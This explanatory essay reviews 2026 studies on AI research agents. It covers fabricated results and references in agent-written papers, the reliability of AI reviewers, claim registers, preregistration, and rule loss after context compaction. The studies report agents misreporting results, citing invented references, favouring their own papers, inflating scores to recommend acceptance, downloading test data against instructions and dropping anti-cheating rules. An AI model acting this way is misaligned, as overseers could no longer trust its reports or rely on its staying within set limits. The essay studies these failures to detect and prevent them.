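*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) compared reviews of manuscripts alone with reviews that also covered the code and logs. Three agents wrote 117 computer science papers, three per agent on each of 13 subjects. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4 and Kimi Code on Kimi K2.5, and newer models have since replaced all three.

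The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automatic tool that sees only the manuscript, scored each paper from 0 to 10. The three agents then reviewed every paper with read-only access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the human researchers inspected each paper and its files together, focusing on whether the numbers and references were real.

| Agent that wrote the papers | Average score, manuscript only | Average score, with files | Papers that didn't match their files | Papers with false references |
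|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Claude Code did about as well as human researchers when judged by manuscripts alone. The same tool gave an average score of 5.59 to 100 human papers that ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted, and 5.34 to 100 that it had rejected. In its written reviews, the tool favoured accepting 23 of the 117 agent papers, but Zhang and colleagues concluded that none was good enough for a leading venue. The tool is a weak filter for human work too, as it favoured accepting 76% of the papers that the conference had accepted and 52% of those it had rejected.

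The lower scores in the reviews with files may not be due to the files alone, because those reviews came from different systems, which were instructed to reject a paper automatically if it didn't match its results. A fairer test would give the same reviewer the same papers with and without the files.

Individual papers show the value of opening the files more clearly than the averages do. A Kimi Code paper on privacy scored 5.30 on its manuscript alone, but all three agents that could open its files gave it 0, the score the guidelines reserve for fabricated or trivial work.

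A reviewer with access to the files may still not use them well. A Claude Code paper on compilers reported tests on 87 benchmark programs, but its files supported only 20. The human inspection found this discrepancy, but the three agents with access to the files had given the paper an average score of 5.33, and only one of the 117 papers scored higher. A team should ask a reviewer to list the claims it compared with the files and where it found each value, so that the team can see which claims are still unchecked.

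The scores also depended heavily on which agent gave them. On the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. Swapping reviewers could therefore change whether a paper passes. The two integrity judges also passed different numbers of submissions.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to strictness rather than to agents favouring themselves, but their averages hint at some favouritism. If scores depended only on the reviewer's strictness and the general quality of the author's papers, each agent would have rated its own papers between 0.2 and 0.6 points lower than it did. Codex had the largest gap, though favouritism may not be the reason. Its papers matched their files most often, and Codex may have given that more weight than the other reviewers did.

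### Two papers that the experts rejected

A paper can match its files and still be poor research. The study *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* asked the people who knew the questions best to judge the answers. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human scientists had submitted to NeurIPS, another leading conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was how to detect that a table of data differs from the data a model was built for.

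Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and extra money for GPUs to write a paper on each question. Experts who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission. They gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They criticised the choice of data and said the conclusions didn't follow. In the data paper, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no such signal would work, which the expert called "a huge leap".

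The agents had received warnings. Each could send its draft to a subagent that saw only the finished PDF, and to three outside review tools. In fifteen rounds, the subagents never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the experts' objections. But they listed fatal problems alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the experiments. A reviewer should name the one objection that would be fatal to the paper, and the team should have the agent answer it first.

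When the review tools disagreed, both agents gave too much weight to the most favourable one. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, while the other tools and the subagents were much more critical. One critical review pointed out that some results depended on single cases. Both agents still cited the favourable verdict in their final reports. Averaging the verdicts wouldn't have been much better, because an agent can settle an objection like the one about single cases by counting the cases.

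The agents' internal checking worked better. The coordinating agent, which was explicitly told to check its subagents' work, caught all five of the misreported results that researchers found in the logs. But a reviewer that catches only 55% of errors would still catch all five about one time in 20. The coordinator's true catch rate could also be lower because mistakes it caught and discussed are easier to find in the logs than ones it missed.

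The agents also withdrew attractive claims when the evidence contradicted them. In the personas project, the agent set out to show that trained traits spread to other behaviours, but dropped this claim when an early test found no effect. It later compared its method with a rival, using the same amount of training for both, and the result overturned its main claim. In the data project, a replication seemed to reverse a negative finding, which would have made a more exciting paper, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The researchers found no sign in either project that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story.

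But negative results can be careless too. The agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data, and then presented the failures as findings. Automatic reviewers may encourage this, since Zhang and colleagues noticed that they gave papers credit for honesty about negative results where human reviewers would not. A claim that no signal works needs as much evidence as a claim that one does, and often more.

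The study covers only two questions, and the experts knew that an AI had written the papers. They had also spent months on their own approaches, which may have made them less open to other approaches. The researchers repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same weaknesses, but stronger models have appeared since. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good work. A reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well, so a team should also test its reviewers on sound reports.

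### Half the claims were false

Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, tested the same auditor with and without the research records, which the study of 117 papers did not do. DiscoveryAgent is a research system that saves each query, its results and the version of the code as a checkpoint. The researchers took 50 claims from its project on classifying variable stars and altered 25 of them to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of 25 and asked an auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol to find the altered claims.

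They measured its success by F1, which combines the share of altered claims that the auditor found (recall) with the share of its accusations that were right (precision):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With DiscoveryAgent's records, the auditor scored 0.965. An auditor that found 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flagged one sound claim would score 0.96. With only the report, the auditor scored 0.268, which corresponds to finding roughly four to eight of the 25. It would have scored 0.67 by calling every claim false.

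The way a system organised its records also affected how much the auditor caught. The same auditor did less well on the records of two other systems, Kosmos and a general coding agent working in a loop. One altered claim from the Kosmos project gave the coverage of some measurements as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six audits caught it, because the true value was in another file that the data summary pointed to. In the coding agent's project, the researchers deleted a warning that the agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three audits missed the deletion because the evidence was spread across several experiments.

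These scores probably represent the easy case. The researchers created each error by making the report disagree with the record, so an auditor could find it by comparing the two. If an agent runs the wrong analysis and reports it faithfully, the report matches the record and the comparison won't reveal the error. Queen and colleagues say that the test doesn't measure whether the science is correct.

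They also tested eight people, who had an hour to find errors in a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. The researchers had inserted false statements into the paper. Four participants had only the paper and the code. The other four also had the checkpoints and an audit agent that could search them and answer questions.

| Average per participant | Paper and code | Audit agent and checkpoints added |
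|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different inserted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The group without the audit agent found one inserted error between them. This suggests that an hour of unaided human review catches few false statements of this kind, even when reviewers have the code. Each group had four people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. The experiment also added the agent and the checkpoints together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

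People still had to judge what the audit agent told them. In one session, the agent reported a numerical error, and the participant pointed to a figure that suggested otherwise. The agent had confused two quantities, and it withdrew the claim. Of the 33 problems that this group reported, 14 matched an inserted error. The other 19 could be real flaws in the original paper or false alarms, so a team should confirm each reported problem before anyone corrects the report.

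An audit agent also found a serious error that nobody had planted. DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data from the internet against its instructions and used it while building a model. The audit identified the round in which this happened, and the researchers blocked the download and reran the work from an earlier checkpoint.

### Choosing between research proposals

Teams also use reviewers to decide what to study next, a judgment that can't be checked against any file. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which AI safety proposals experienced researchers prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, with four researchers scoring each proposal. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher confidently scored at least two points apart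 on a five-point scale.

Other researchers' scores agreed with that preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, give or take about ten points. Chance could explain the other models' results, including those of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though both were among the best models on general tests of agents.

The human figure is less impressive than it looks, because Baig and colleagues deliberately kept the clearest cases. Before the discussions and filtering, researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. A single expert's opinion of a proposal is therefore weak evidence too. In a comment on the LessWrong version of *TASTE*, a reader estimated that people had spent only about ten minutes per proposal and noted that the models couldn't search the web. People and models might both do better with more time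 and information.

The models also had biases that a team can reduce. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, so a team should ask in both orders and ignore any preference that changes with the order. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite instructions to avoid this.

A model that judges written proposals poorly may still be good at research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks while a separate coding agent carried them out. The best human expert needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model saw the result of each experiment before designing the next, whereas the models in TASTE had only the text of the proposals. If a team can't decide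 between two proposals, it may learn more from a small pilot of each than from another round of votes.

### Planting errors to test a reviewer

A team can measure its own reviewers as Queen and colleagues did, by inserting known errors into copies of reports that someone has already checked carefully. For the invented corpus, these errors could include a validation score presented as a test score, a missing run, a conclusion broader than its evidence and a citation to a report that only repeats the claim. The reviewer shouldn't know how many errors there are. Some copies should contain none, so that the team can also count false alarms. As in the test of the framework, the copies must stay outside the corpus.

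Suppose reviewer A finds 12 of 20 planted errors. Its sensitivity, the share of errors it catches, is 60%. With only 20 errors, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%, which is too wide to distinguish a fairly good reviewer from a poor one. The overall rate can also hide differences between types of error. If the reviewer found all ten wrong numbers but only two of ten faulty arguments, the team needs another reviewer for the arguments.

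Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. An inserted error often clashes with the sentences around it, while an agent that makes a real mistake tends to write the rest of the report to fit it. A record of errors that earlier reviews missed is a good source of realistic errors to plant.

### Using the overlap to estimate what both missed

A team can also estimate the number of undetected real errors without planting errors. Ecologists use capture–recapture to estimate the size of animal populations. They mark and release some animals, then see how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. For reports, two reviewers check the same material separately, and the team counts the confirmed errors that both found.

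Suppose reviewer A finds 30 errors and reviewer B finds 24, with 12 in common. Reviewer B found 12 of A's 30 errors, or 40%. If B also found 40% of all the errors, its 24 imply a total of

30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together, the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different errors, which leaves about 18 that neither saw. The counts are small, so the estimate is uncertain. An approximate 95% interval for the total number of errors runs from 42, which would mean the reviewers missed none, to 75.

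The calculation assumes that B is equally likely to find an error whether or not A finds it. A shared blind spot breaks this assumption. If the reports contain another 40 errors that neither reviewer could notice, the counts are still 30, 24 and 12 and the estimate is still 60, but the true total is 100. The estimate from two copies of one model is therefore better read as a minimum. Errors that are obvious to everyone also make the estimate too low, because they increase the overlap.

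Reviewers who look for different things cause the opposite problem. If A checks numbers and B checks arguments, they will find few of the same errors, and the estimate will be too high. The method works best for one type of error at a time, with two reviewers who can both find that type but have different weaknesses. False alarms also distort the result, so the team should remove them before counting.

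### What 30 clean reports say about the other 170

Carefully auditing every report may be impractical, but the team can use a random sample to estimate an upper limit on how many bad ones remain. It first has to define a bad report, for example as one whose evidence doesn't support its main conclusion, and then pick reports at random. The team may also want to audit reports that many others rely on, but it can include these in the estimate only if they were also picked at random.

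Suppose the auditor checks 30 of the 200 reports and finds no bad ones. If the corpus contained D bad reports, the chance of drawing none of them would be

(170/200) × (169/199) × … , with D factors

The chance of a clean sample is 5.6% if 17 reports are bad and 4.6% if 18 are. At 95% confidence, the clean sample therefore rules out 18 or more bad reports but not 17, which is one in twelve. The team would need a clean sample of 51 to rule out 10 or more.

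This assumes the auditor recognises every bad report in the sample. If the auditor recognises only 60% of them, the corpus could still contain about 30 bad reports even after 30 sampled reports all look clean.

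## Set rules for the team so that errors do not build up

An audit at the end of the month comes too late to stop agents from building on a bad result. A team can prevent much of the damage by checking claims as it works, but it needs an up-to-date record of what it believes and why. The reports can't serve as that record, because each contains many claims and their text stays the same when the evidence changes.

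### A register with one entry per claim

A claim register is a database with one entry for every claim that other work relies on. It can build on the evidence records that Yin and colleagues propose, which let a team invalidate a claim without rewriting its history. *ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes a research system that already keeps such a register and marks each experimental claim as supported, partially supported or invalidated.

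After the audit of the Repetition Law, its entry in the invented corpus could look like this.

| Field | Entry for claim 31 |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | Repeating the training data makes small language models lose accuracy on old tasks |
| Scope tested | At most six small models, all trained by this team |
| Root sources in favour | Runs 305 to 307 (report 17): average loss 2.4 points, 95% interval from a loss of 12.3 to a gain of 7.5. Runs 1630 to 1632 (report 90): average loss 4 points, interval from a loss of 10.3 to a gain of 2.3 |
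| Root sources against | Runs 1466 and 1467 (report 81): no loss |
| Status | Conjecture, because both intervals include zero |
| Dependent claims | Claim 44 (report 58), claim 102 (report 104), claim 188 (report 200) |
| Next test | Equal training steps with and without repeated data, 16 runs per group |
| History | Day 3: observed once. Day 12: report 72 calls it a law. Day 31: back to conjecture |

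The status can take five values:

- **Conjecture:** nobody has tested the claim, or chance could explain the results.
- **Observed once:** one set of runs supports the claim, and noise is an unlikely explanation.
- **Repeated:** new runs, planned in advance, gave the same result.
- **Confirmed outside the team:** other researchers found it with their own code and data.
- **Withdrawn:** the team no longer stands behind it.

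A claim's status applies only to its stated scope. To extend a claim from one model to all small models, an agent must open a new entry, which starts as a conjecture.

### Registering a test before running it

Before a test that could raise a claim's status, the agent records the data split, the measure, the number of seeds and the result that would count against the claim. Exploratory runs don't need a plan, but they can't raise a claim's status. In the example of 200 hypotheses, the team would have to record plans for only the 15 retests.

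The preregistration rule comes from medicine and psychology. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, describes a 2015 project in which 97% of the original psychology studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did. Registered studies have since tended to report smaller effects and more null results. This is consistent with registration working, but careful researchers may also be more likely to register.

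Vaccaro argues that registration is useful even when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, because cheap reruns make it easier to search for a good result. Critics say registration is pointless for such experiments because anyone can rerun them, but Vaccaro replies that rerunning the published version doesn't reveal the versions that came before it. In a simulation of 2,430 versions of one experiment on language models, the estimated effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

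An agent could still explore first and then register whatever worked. Vaccaro's template relies on researchers to list their pilot tests honestly, but in an agent team, the software that starts the runs can attach the list automatically.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* tests a stricter version, in which researchers fix the whole analysis and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The experiment used two tasks with no real effect and 11 ways of setting up the analysis, some of which produced a false effect. When they did, the effect disappeared on the next model in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. In the part of the study that was itself registered, it disappeared in six cases out of seven. The method therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it. The invented team could register its plan and then test claim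 31 on a small model released afterwards.

### Keeping the runs that failed

Failed runs are expensive to repeat. *The Last Human-Written Paper* analyses 24,008 agent runs on research engineering tasks and finds that failures accounted for 90.2% of the cost. In one case, an agent tried an approach after 19 minutes, dropped it, and tried it again after almost six hours because it had no record of the first failure.

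A record of failures can also narrow an agent's search. *The Last Human-Written Paper* compares two agents on five tasks, one given a conventional write-up and the other a structured record that included earlier failures. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the agent with the record made useful progress sooner on all five tasks and finished ahead on three. On the other two, it followed the recorded advice, while the agent with the write-up found a better approach that wasn't in the record. The older Sonnet 4.5 did better on both with the record than with the write-up.

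Five tasks are too few to support a general rule about strong models. A sensible compromise is to list every failure with the model and settings that produced it, and to let some agents start without reading the list of failures.

### Promoting a claim only with new runs

An agent may cite internal reports as reasons to investigate a conjecture, but it needs new runs to promote the conjecture. The software can enforce this by rejecting any promotion request that lists no new run numbers. The new runs take additional computing time.

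*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar rule. Its system can use results from earlier projects to plan a new one, but never counts them as evidence in it. The system also links each hypothesis to an experiment, a finding and a claim, and writes the paper only when every claim it keeps has a complete chain of these links.

In EviGraph's finished papers, 37.85% of claims had traceable support, compared with 27% for the best rival system using the same model. The researchers didn't test the parts of EviGraph separately, so it is unclear how much the rule about earlier results contributed. The percentage is low partly because the count was strict and included vague claims. Still, the result suggests that a writing agent can add unsupported claims after the evidence has passed the check, so the team has to check the final text too.

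The rule that a law must predict a new result before the team uses its name can take the most work to follow, since testing the Anchor Law would require about 250 runs.

### Sending a withdrawal to everything that relies on it

When the team withdraws a claim, the software should mark every dependent claim for review and notify the agents using it. Adding a correction to the store is not enough. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test in which agents whose memory only grew did worse than agents with no memory once earlier facts had reversed, while revoking the contradicted entries kept accuracy up. Auditors need the old version, but a search by a working agent should return it only if it is labeled as withdrawn.

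The software also has to record how a claim's sources combine. The claim that replay prevents most of the forgetting in one model depends on comparing a run without replay to run 412, which used it. If the team withdraws either run, the comparison fails. A claim supported by two independent experiments can still hold if the team withdraws one of them.

Kumar, Lagun and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch*, built a ledger in which a claim stands as long as at least one sufficient set of sources is intact and no required premise has failed. They also built a simplified imitation of EviGraph that marks everything downstream of a bad result. It wrongly flagged 30.3% of the claims that still had another sufficient source, which would lead a team to rerun work unnecessarily.

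Missing links do disproportionate harm. When Kumar and colleagues removed 5% of the links from artificial research records, 17.2% of the statements that should have been blocked stayed usable. False links are also dangerous because they can make a claim appear to have a second source. When the researchers added 10% extra links, 23.4% of the invalid statements were not blocked.

The ledger also flagged the outdated statement for each of 13 real corrections from nine scientific software projects. But Kumar and colleagues entered the links themselves, so this shows that the software works when the links are right. They haven't yet tested whether agents enter the right links. A team can catch some omissions by comparing the reports an agent opened with those it declared.

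### Why agents forget written rules

In February 2026, a user ran three agents on Claude Opus 4.6 for about two weeks, with shared files and a messaging system. The agents commented too often on a forecasting site and settled forecasting questions wrongly, so the user gave them rules, including a limit of one comment an hour. The agents eventually forgot the rules. The user then told them to write the rules down and check the list, but after a while they forgot to check it.

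Shortened working records probably contributed, although one person's informal account can't establish the cause. Shortening can also make an agent more careful. After its record was shortened, one agent refused to carry out its own earlier plan because the plan exploited flaws in the site. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out that a summary is a new text that can change what seems settled and how cautious the agent should be.

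*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how many rules agents keep when they summarize. Agents had to rebuild a program under three rules against cheating, and the instructions for each summary explicitly said to keep constraints. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules and the tenth left out about two. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73, so models differ widely and newer ones may do better.

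In a separate sample of 44 real coding sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, 35.9% of those about how to work, and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Most rules for a research team are about how to work. Progress on the task often survives because the agent can reread its files, so a team that checks only the results may not notice that the rules are gone. Salle and colleagues did not find that losing the rules caused the cheating, which had begun before the first summary.

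*The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026) reports a steeper loss with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Recall of safety rules was 53% after one round of compaction and 10% by the fifth, even though the prompt included an instruction to keep them.

A claim's status can disappear in the same way. In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave memory systems pairs of conversations that differed only in whether a statement came from the user or from a source without the user's authority. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model, some stored notes gave statements from the unauthorised source more authority than they deserved. The other combination avoided this only by storing none of those statements. When the researchers saved an authority label with each note, unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and success on legitimate tasks hardly changed.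 These were customer-service tasks, but a research agent could just as easily shorten "we suspect that repetition causes forgetting" to "repetition causes forgetting".

The software that stores reports should therefore hold the status and enforce the rules. It can do five things without relying on an agent's memory:

- Refuse to start a confirmatory run that has no registered plan.
- Keep the record of every run, including failures.
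- Reject a promotion that lists no new runs.
- Return a claim's current status whenever an agent retrieves it.
- Mark dependent claims when the team withdraws one.

Agents shouldn't be able to edit these checks. The software can't determine whether a prediction is new or whether a sentence matches its evidence, so a reviewer has to approve both.

### Agent-native research artifacts and their proposed lineage

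In April 2026, *The Last Human-Written Paper* proposed replacing the research paper with a package of files called an agent-native research artifact. Its four parts contain the claims and reasoning, the code and settings, the history of decisions and dead ends, and the raw results. Every claim has a status, a pointer to its proof and a description of what would falsify it. This is close to a claim register for one project.

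Agents answered 93.7% of 450 questions correctly with these artifacts, compared with 72.4% when they had a paper and its code or the closest equivalent. On 150 reproduction tasks, they scored 64.4% with the artifacts and 57.4% without them. Some of the advantage comes from expert marking schemes and records of failed runs, which the artifacts drew on and the other agents didn't have. The gap was smaller on questions that the paper alone could answer (95.6% against 80.8%).

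The researchers also planted 115 errors in 23 artifacts, and a reviewing agent found 95. It caught all 23 claims that cited a nonexistent experiment and all 23 that recommended an approach the artifact recorded as a dead end. But it found only 5 of the 23 experiments that pointed to a missing claim. An ordinary program could detect these by checking the links. In 17 of the 23 artifacts, the agent rounded up its average score just enough to recommend acceptance, so a team should use such an agent's findings but ignore its overall score.

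The lineage mechanism is still a proposal, and nobody has tested it on a chain of artifacts. Each artifact would name the artifacts it builds on and state only what it adds, so that reviewers could check the addition alone. Agents using an artifact would repair outdated parts and send corrections back to its source.

When reports cite each other, checking only what a new report adds would be risky. Report 58 might add a sound experiment on learning rates but rely on a false claim from report 17. The reviewer would need to see the current status of that claim, and any correction to it would have to reach the reports that build on it as well as report 17.

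### Spending 120 hours on 1,200 hours of work

Suppose a full review takes six hours per report. Reviewing all 200 reports would take 1,200 hours, but the team has 120, enough for 20 reports. The team could review only five if each took three days, the time Gusev and Bernal Neira estimated per item.

The team should start with the claims whose failure would do the most damage. *The Last Human-Written Paper* suggests giving priority to claims with many dependents, and the register makes these easy to count, including indirect ones. It also makes sense to consider how likely a claim is to be wrong:

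priority = chance that the claim is wrong × number of dependent claims

A claim with a 10% chance of being wrong and 40 dependents has a priority of 4. One with a 50% chance and 4 dependents has a priority of 2, so the team should check the first claim earlier even though it is more likely to be true. The chances will be rough guesses, based on quick checks such as whether a claim's numbers can be traced to the runs that produced them.

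The team could spend 72 hours on the 12 reports with the highest-priority claims and 48 hours on 8 reports chosen at random from the other 188. Without the random sample, the team would never review a report that no other report depends on, and wouldn't know how bad the other 188 were.

A sample of eight reports can reveal only widespread problems. If a fifth of the 188 reports were bad, the sample would have an 84% chance of including at least one of them. If all eight were sound, as many as 57 of the 188 could still be bad at 95% confidence, and more if the reviewer misses errors. If two of the eight were bad, the best estimate would be that 25% of the 188 are bad, with an interval from 3% to 65%. In that case, the team should stop adding reports and use the remaining hours to find out what went wrong.

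### Whether strict gates suppress odd results

Gates stop some good claims along with the bad ones. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (Chen, Yu and Wang, 2026), an agent compared 2,335 claims with the evidence supplied for them. It sent back 1,270 of the 1,435 claims whose evidence was missing, mixed or contrary, but also 295 of the 900 claims that the evidence supported. If the team deleted every claim that failed this check, it would lose about a third of its supported claims.

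A gate does much less damage if it controls only the status of a claim. In ARIS, a failed integrity audit prevents the affected claim from counting as fully supported but doesn't stop the work. An agent with a strange result can keep investigating it and show it to others as a conjecture. Vaccaro similarly argues that surprising discoveries become more convincing when researchers label them as exploratory and then confirm them in a registered test.

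Contrary results should be easier to add to the register than favourable ones. An agent should be able to add a result to the "against" field as soon as the run is traceable. Report 81 covers only two models, so a rule requiring strong evidence for every entry would have excluded it and made claim 31 look better supported than it is.

The delay is still a drawback, especially when an agent can't get computing time for a retest. A team can reserve part of its budget for unregistered exploration and record how long promising conjectures wait. If many of them pass their tests after long delays, the gate is too slow.

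### Which rules have been tested on agents

Most of these rules make sense by analogy with human science, and the direct evidence from agents is uneven.

| Rule | Evidence from AI systems | Source in human practice |
|---|---|---|
| Register tests first | *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* tested a strict version, but not on agent teams | Clinical trials and psychology |
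| Keep failed runs | Single agents started faster on five tasks but finished behind on two | Journals of negative results |
| Promote only with new runs | Ren and colleagues tested a related rule as part of a whole system | Replication |
| Predict before naming a law | No direct test | Philosophy of science |
| Pass on withdrawals | Kumar and colleagues tested the software, with links they supplied | Retractions and corrections |
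| Store status as a field | Zhan and colleagues tested authority labels on customer-service tasks | Provenance records |

No published experiment seems to have tested the full set of rules on a team that builds on its own reports. A team could run a small test itself by giving two groups of agents the same questions and the same planted false claim, and enforcing the rules for only one group. After a week, it could count how many reports in each group still rely on the false claim and how many sound findings each group has produced.

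## Decide what to publish and how to label it

A team's rules protect only its own store. After publication, search engines index the report, people cite it and other teams' agents retrieve it. None of their copies change when the team withdraws a claim.

Nobody seems to have measured what happens after a collection of reports that cite each other is published. The best available evidence is about invented references, which are easy to track because readers can check whether the cited work exists.

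### How far invented references travel

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of recent articles in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal papers. The researchers looked up each reference's title in two large databases and found a match for 95.1%. They then used GPT-4o mini to discard entries that weren't academic references, cleaned up the remaining titles and searched for them on Google Scholar.

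A title without a match may just be obscure or badly formatted, so the researchers didn't label any individual reference as invented. The share of references without a match had been stable until late 2022, and they counted only the rise above that level. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which mostly covers social science and law. If those trends continued to the end of the year, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

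That total is partly a projection, and nearly two thirds of the monthly figure behind it comes from the PubMed Central sample. Zhao and colleagues still have good reasons to call the total conservative. A reference needed only a loose title match to pass. It also passed if Google Scholar showed several papers citing that title, so an invented reference counted as real if enough authors had copied it.

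Most of the affected papers contained only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Removing the obviously bad papers would therefore leave most of the problem.

Moderators and journals stopped only a minority of the invented references. Invented references were about 4.5 times as common in papers that arXiv rejected as in those it accepted, but an estimated 78.8% still got through because moderators don't systematically check reference lists. The researchers also traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to their published versions, which still contained 85.3% of the invented references. The two percentages describe different archives, so multiplying them wouldn't give the share that gets past both moderators and journals.

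Google Scholar lists a growing number of works that other papers cite but nobody can find, so an agent that looks up an invented title may find an entry for it. This effect has been measured. Zhao and colleagues also expect future models to learn the false references from these papers, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

### Why the Lancet audit found far fewer

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published another audit as a letter in *The Lancet*, also in May 2026. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), about one paper in 277 from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that didn't exist, up from one in 458 in 2025 and one in 2,828 in 2023.

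The two audits' results are far apart when put in the same unit, even though their percentages look close. One paper in 277 is 0.36% of papers, while the other audit's figure is 0.27% of references, and a PubMed Central paper has about 51 references.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What they counted | The rise in titles without a match | Individual references judged to be fabricated |
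| Biomedical result | 0.27% of references, August 2025 | 1 in 277 papers, early 2026 |
| Invented references per 100 papers | About 14 | About 0.5 |

The last row for Topaz and colleagues uses their average over the whole period, 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

Much of the gap probably comes from what the Lancet audit left out. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that the audit checked only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%. A work that doesn't exist is less likely to have an identifier, so the excluded references may well contain most of the invented ones. Practical Neurology notes that the researchers also estimated how often the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed. The Lancet figure is therefore best read as a minimum.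 The other audit's excess could include some real works that the databases don't cover, but both audits found a steep rise.

Corrections are rare. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers the audit flagged were still in the literature without a correction. A team that plans to publish first and fix mistakes later should expect most readers to keep the uncorrected version.

Zhang and colleagues found that agent-written papers also often contain false references, but a program can check before release that every outside reference exists. Checking that a real source supports the sentence citing it is much harder, and Zhao and colleagues consider unsupported citations the more common problem.

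### What a DOI certifies

A DOI is a permanent identifier that an archive registers for a document, along with its title, authors and date. It makes a document look established, but anyone with an account on an open archive can get one.

*The Ghost Couple* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) starts with the names that language models give to fictional experts. When asked for two fictional scientists, Claude Sonnet 4 named both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 23% of its answers. The researchers found these and similar names on academic sites, sometimes next to the titles of journals that don't exist. They searched Zenodo, CERN's open archive, for two of those journal titles and found 1,655 records with apparently invented authors. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 records, although they hadn't searched for that name.

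The dates are strong evidence of deliberate deception. The records gave publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but uploaders can set those dates freely. DataCite, which registers Zenodo's DOIs, logs the registration time itself, and it registered 99% of these records in March or April 2026.

A DOI therefore shows that someone deposited a record with a certain description, and the agency's timestamp shows when. It doesn't show that the authors or the journal exist, that the publication date is true or that anyone reviewed the work. An auditor who finds a DOI in a reference list should compare the publication date with the timestamp and look up the journal.

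Most of the damage these records could do has not happened yet. As of May 2026, the academic search engine Semantic Scholar had indexed none of the 1,655, and Brzozowski and Chung report that real papers had not begun to cite them. But any service that collects DataCite's records could still import them. An honest team could also get equally valid DOIs for 200 reports that nobody had checked.

### How archives have responded

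arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, almost twice as many as two years earlier. They led to almost 9,000 support tickets, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv's own announcement of a new limit. Since 1 October, each person may submit two new papers a month and have three active submissions at a time. At that rate, one person would need more than eight years to submit the invented corpus. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools.

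The limit may not address the main cause of the growth. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a fairly small share of authors who submit many low-quality papers, as Gault (2026) reports. But Contaldi (2026) found that mathematics submissions rose from 3,945 to 8,203 between September 2025 and September 2026, and that two thirds of the increase came from growth in the number of authors. Contaldi did not assess the papers' quality, so Dietterich could still be right about the low-quality ones. In October, the first month under the limit, submissions reached a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though there might have been even more without the limit.

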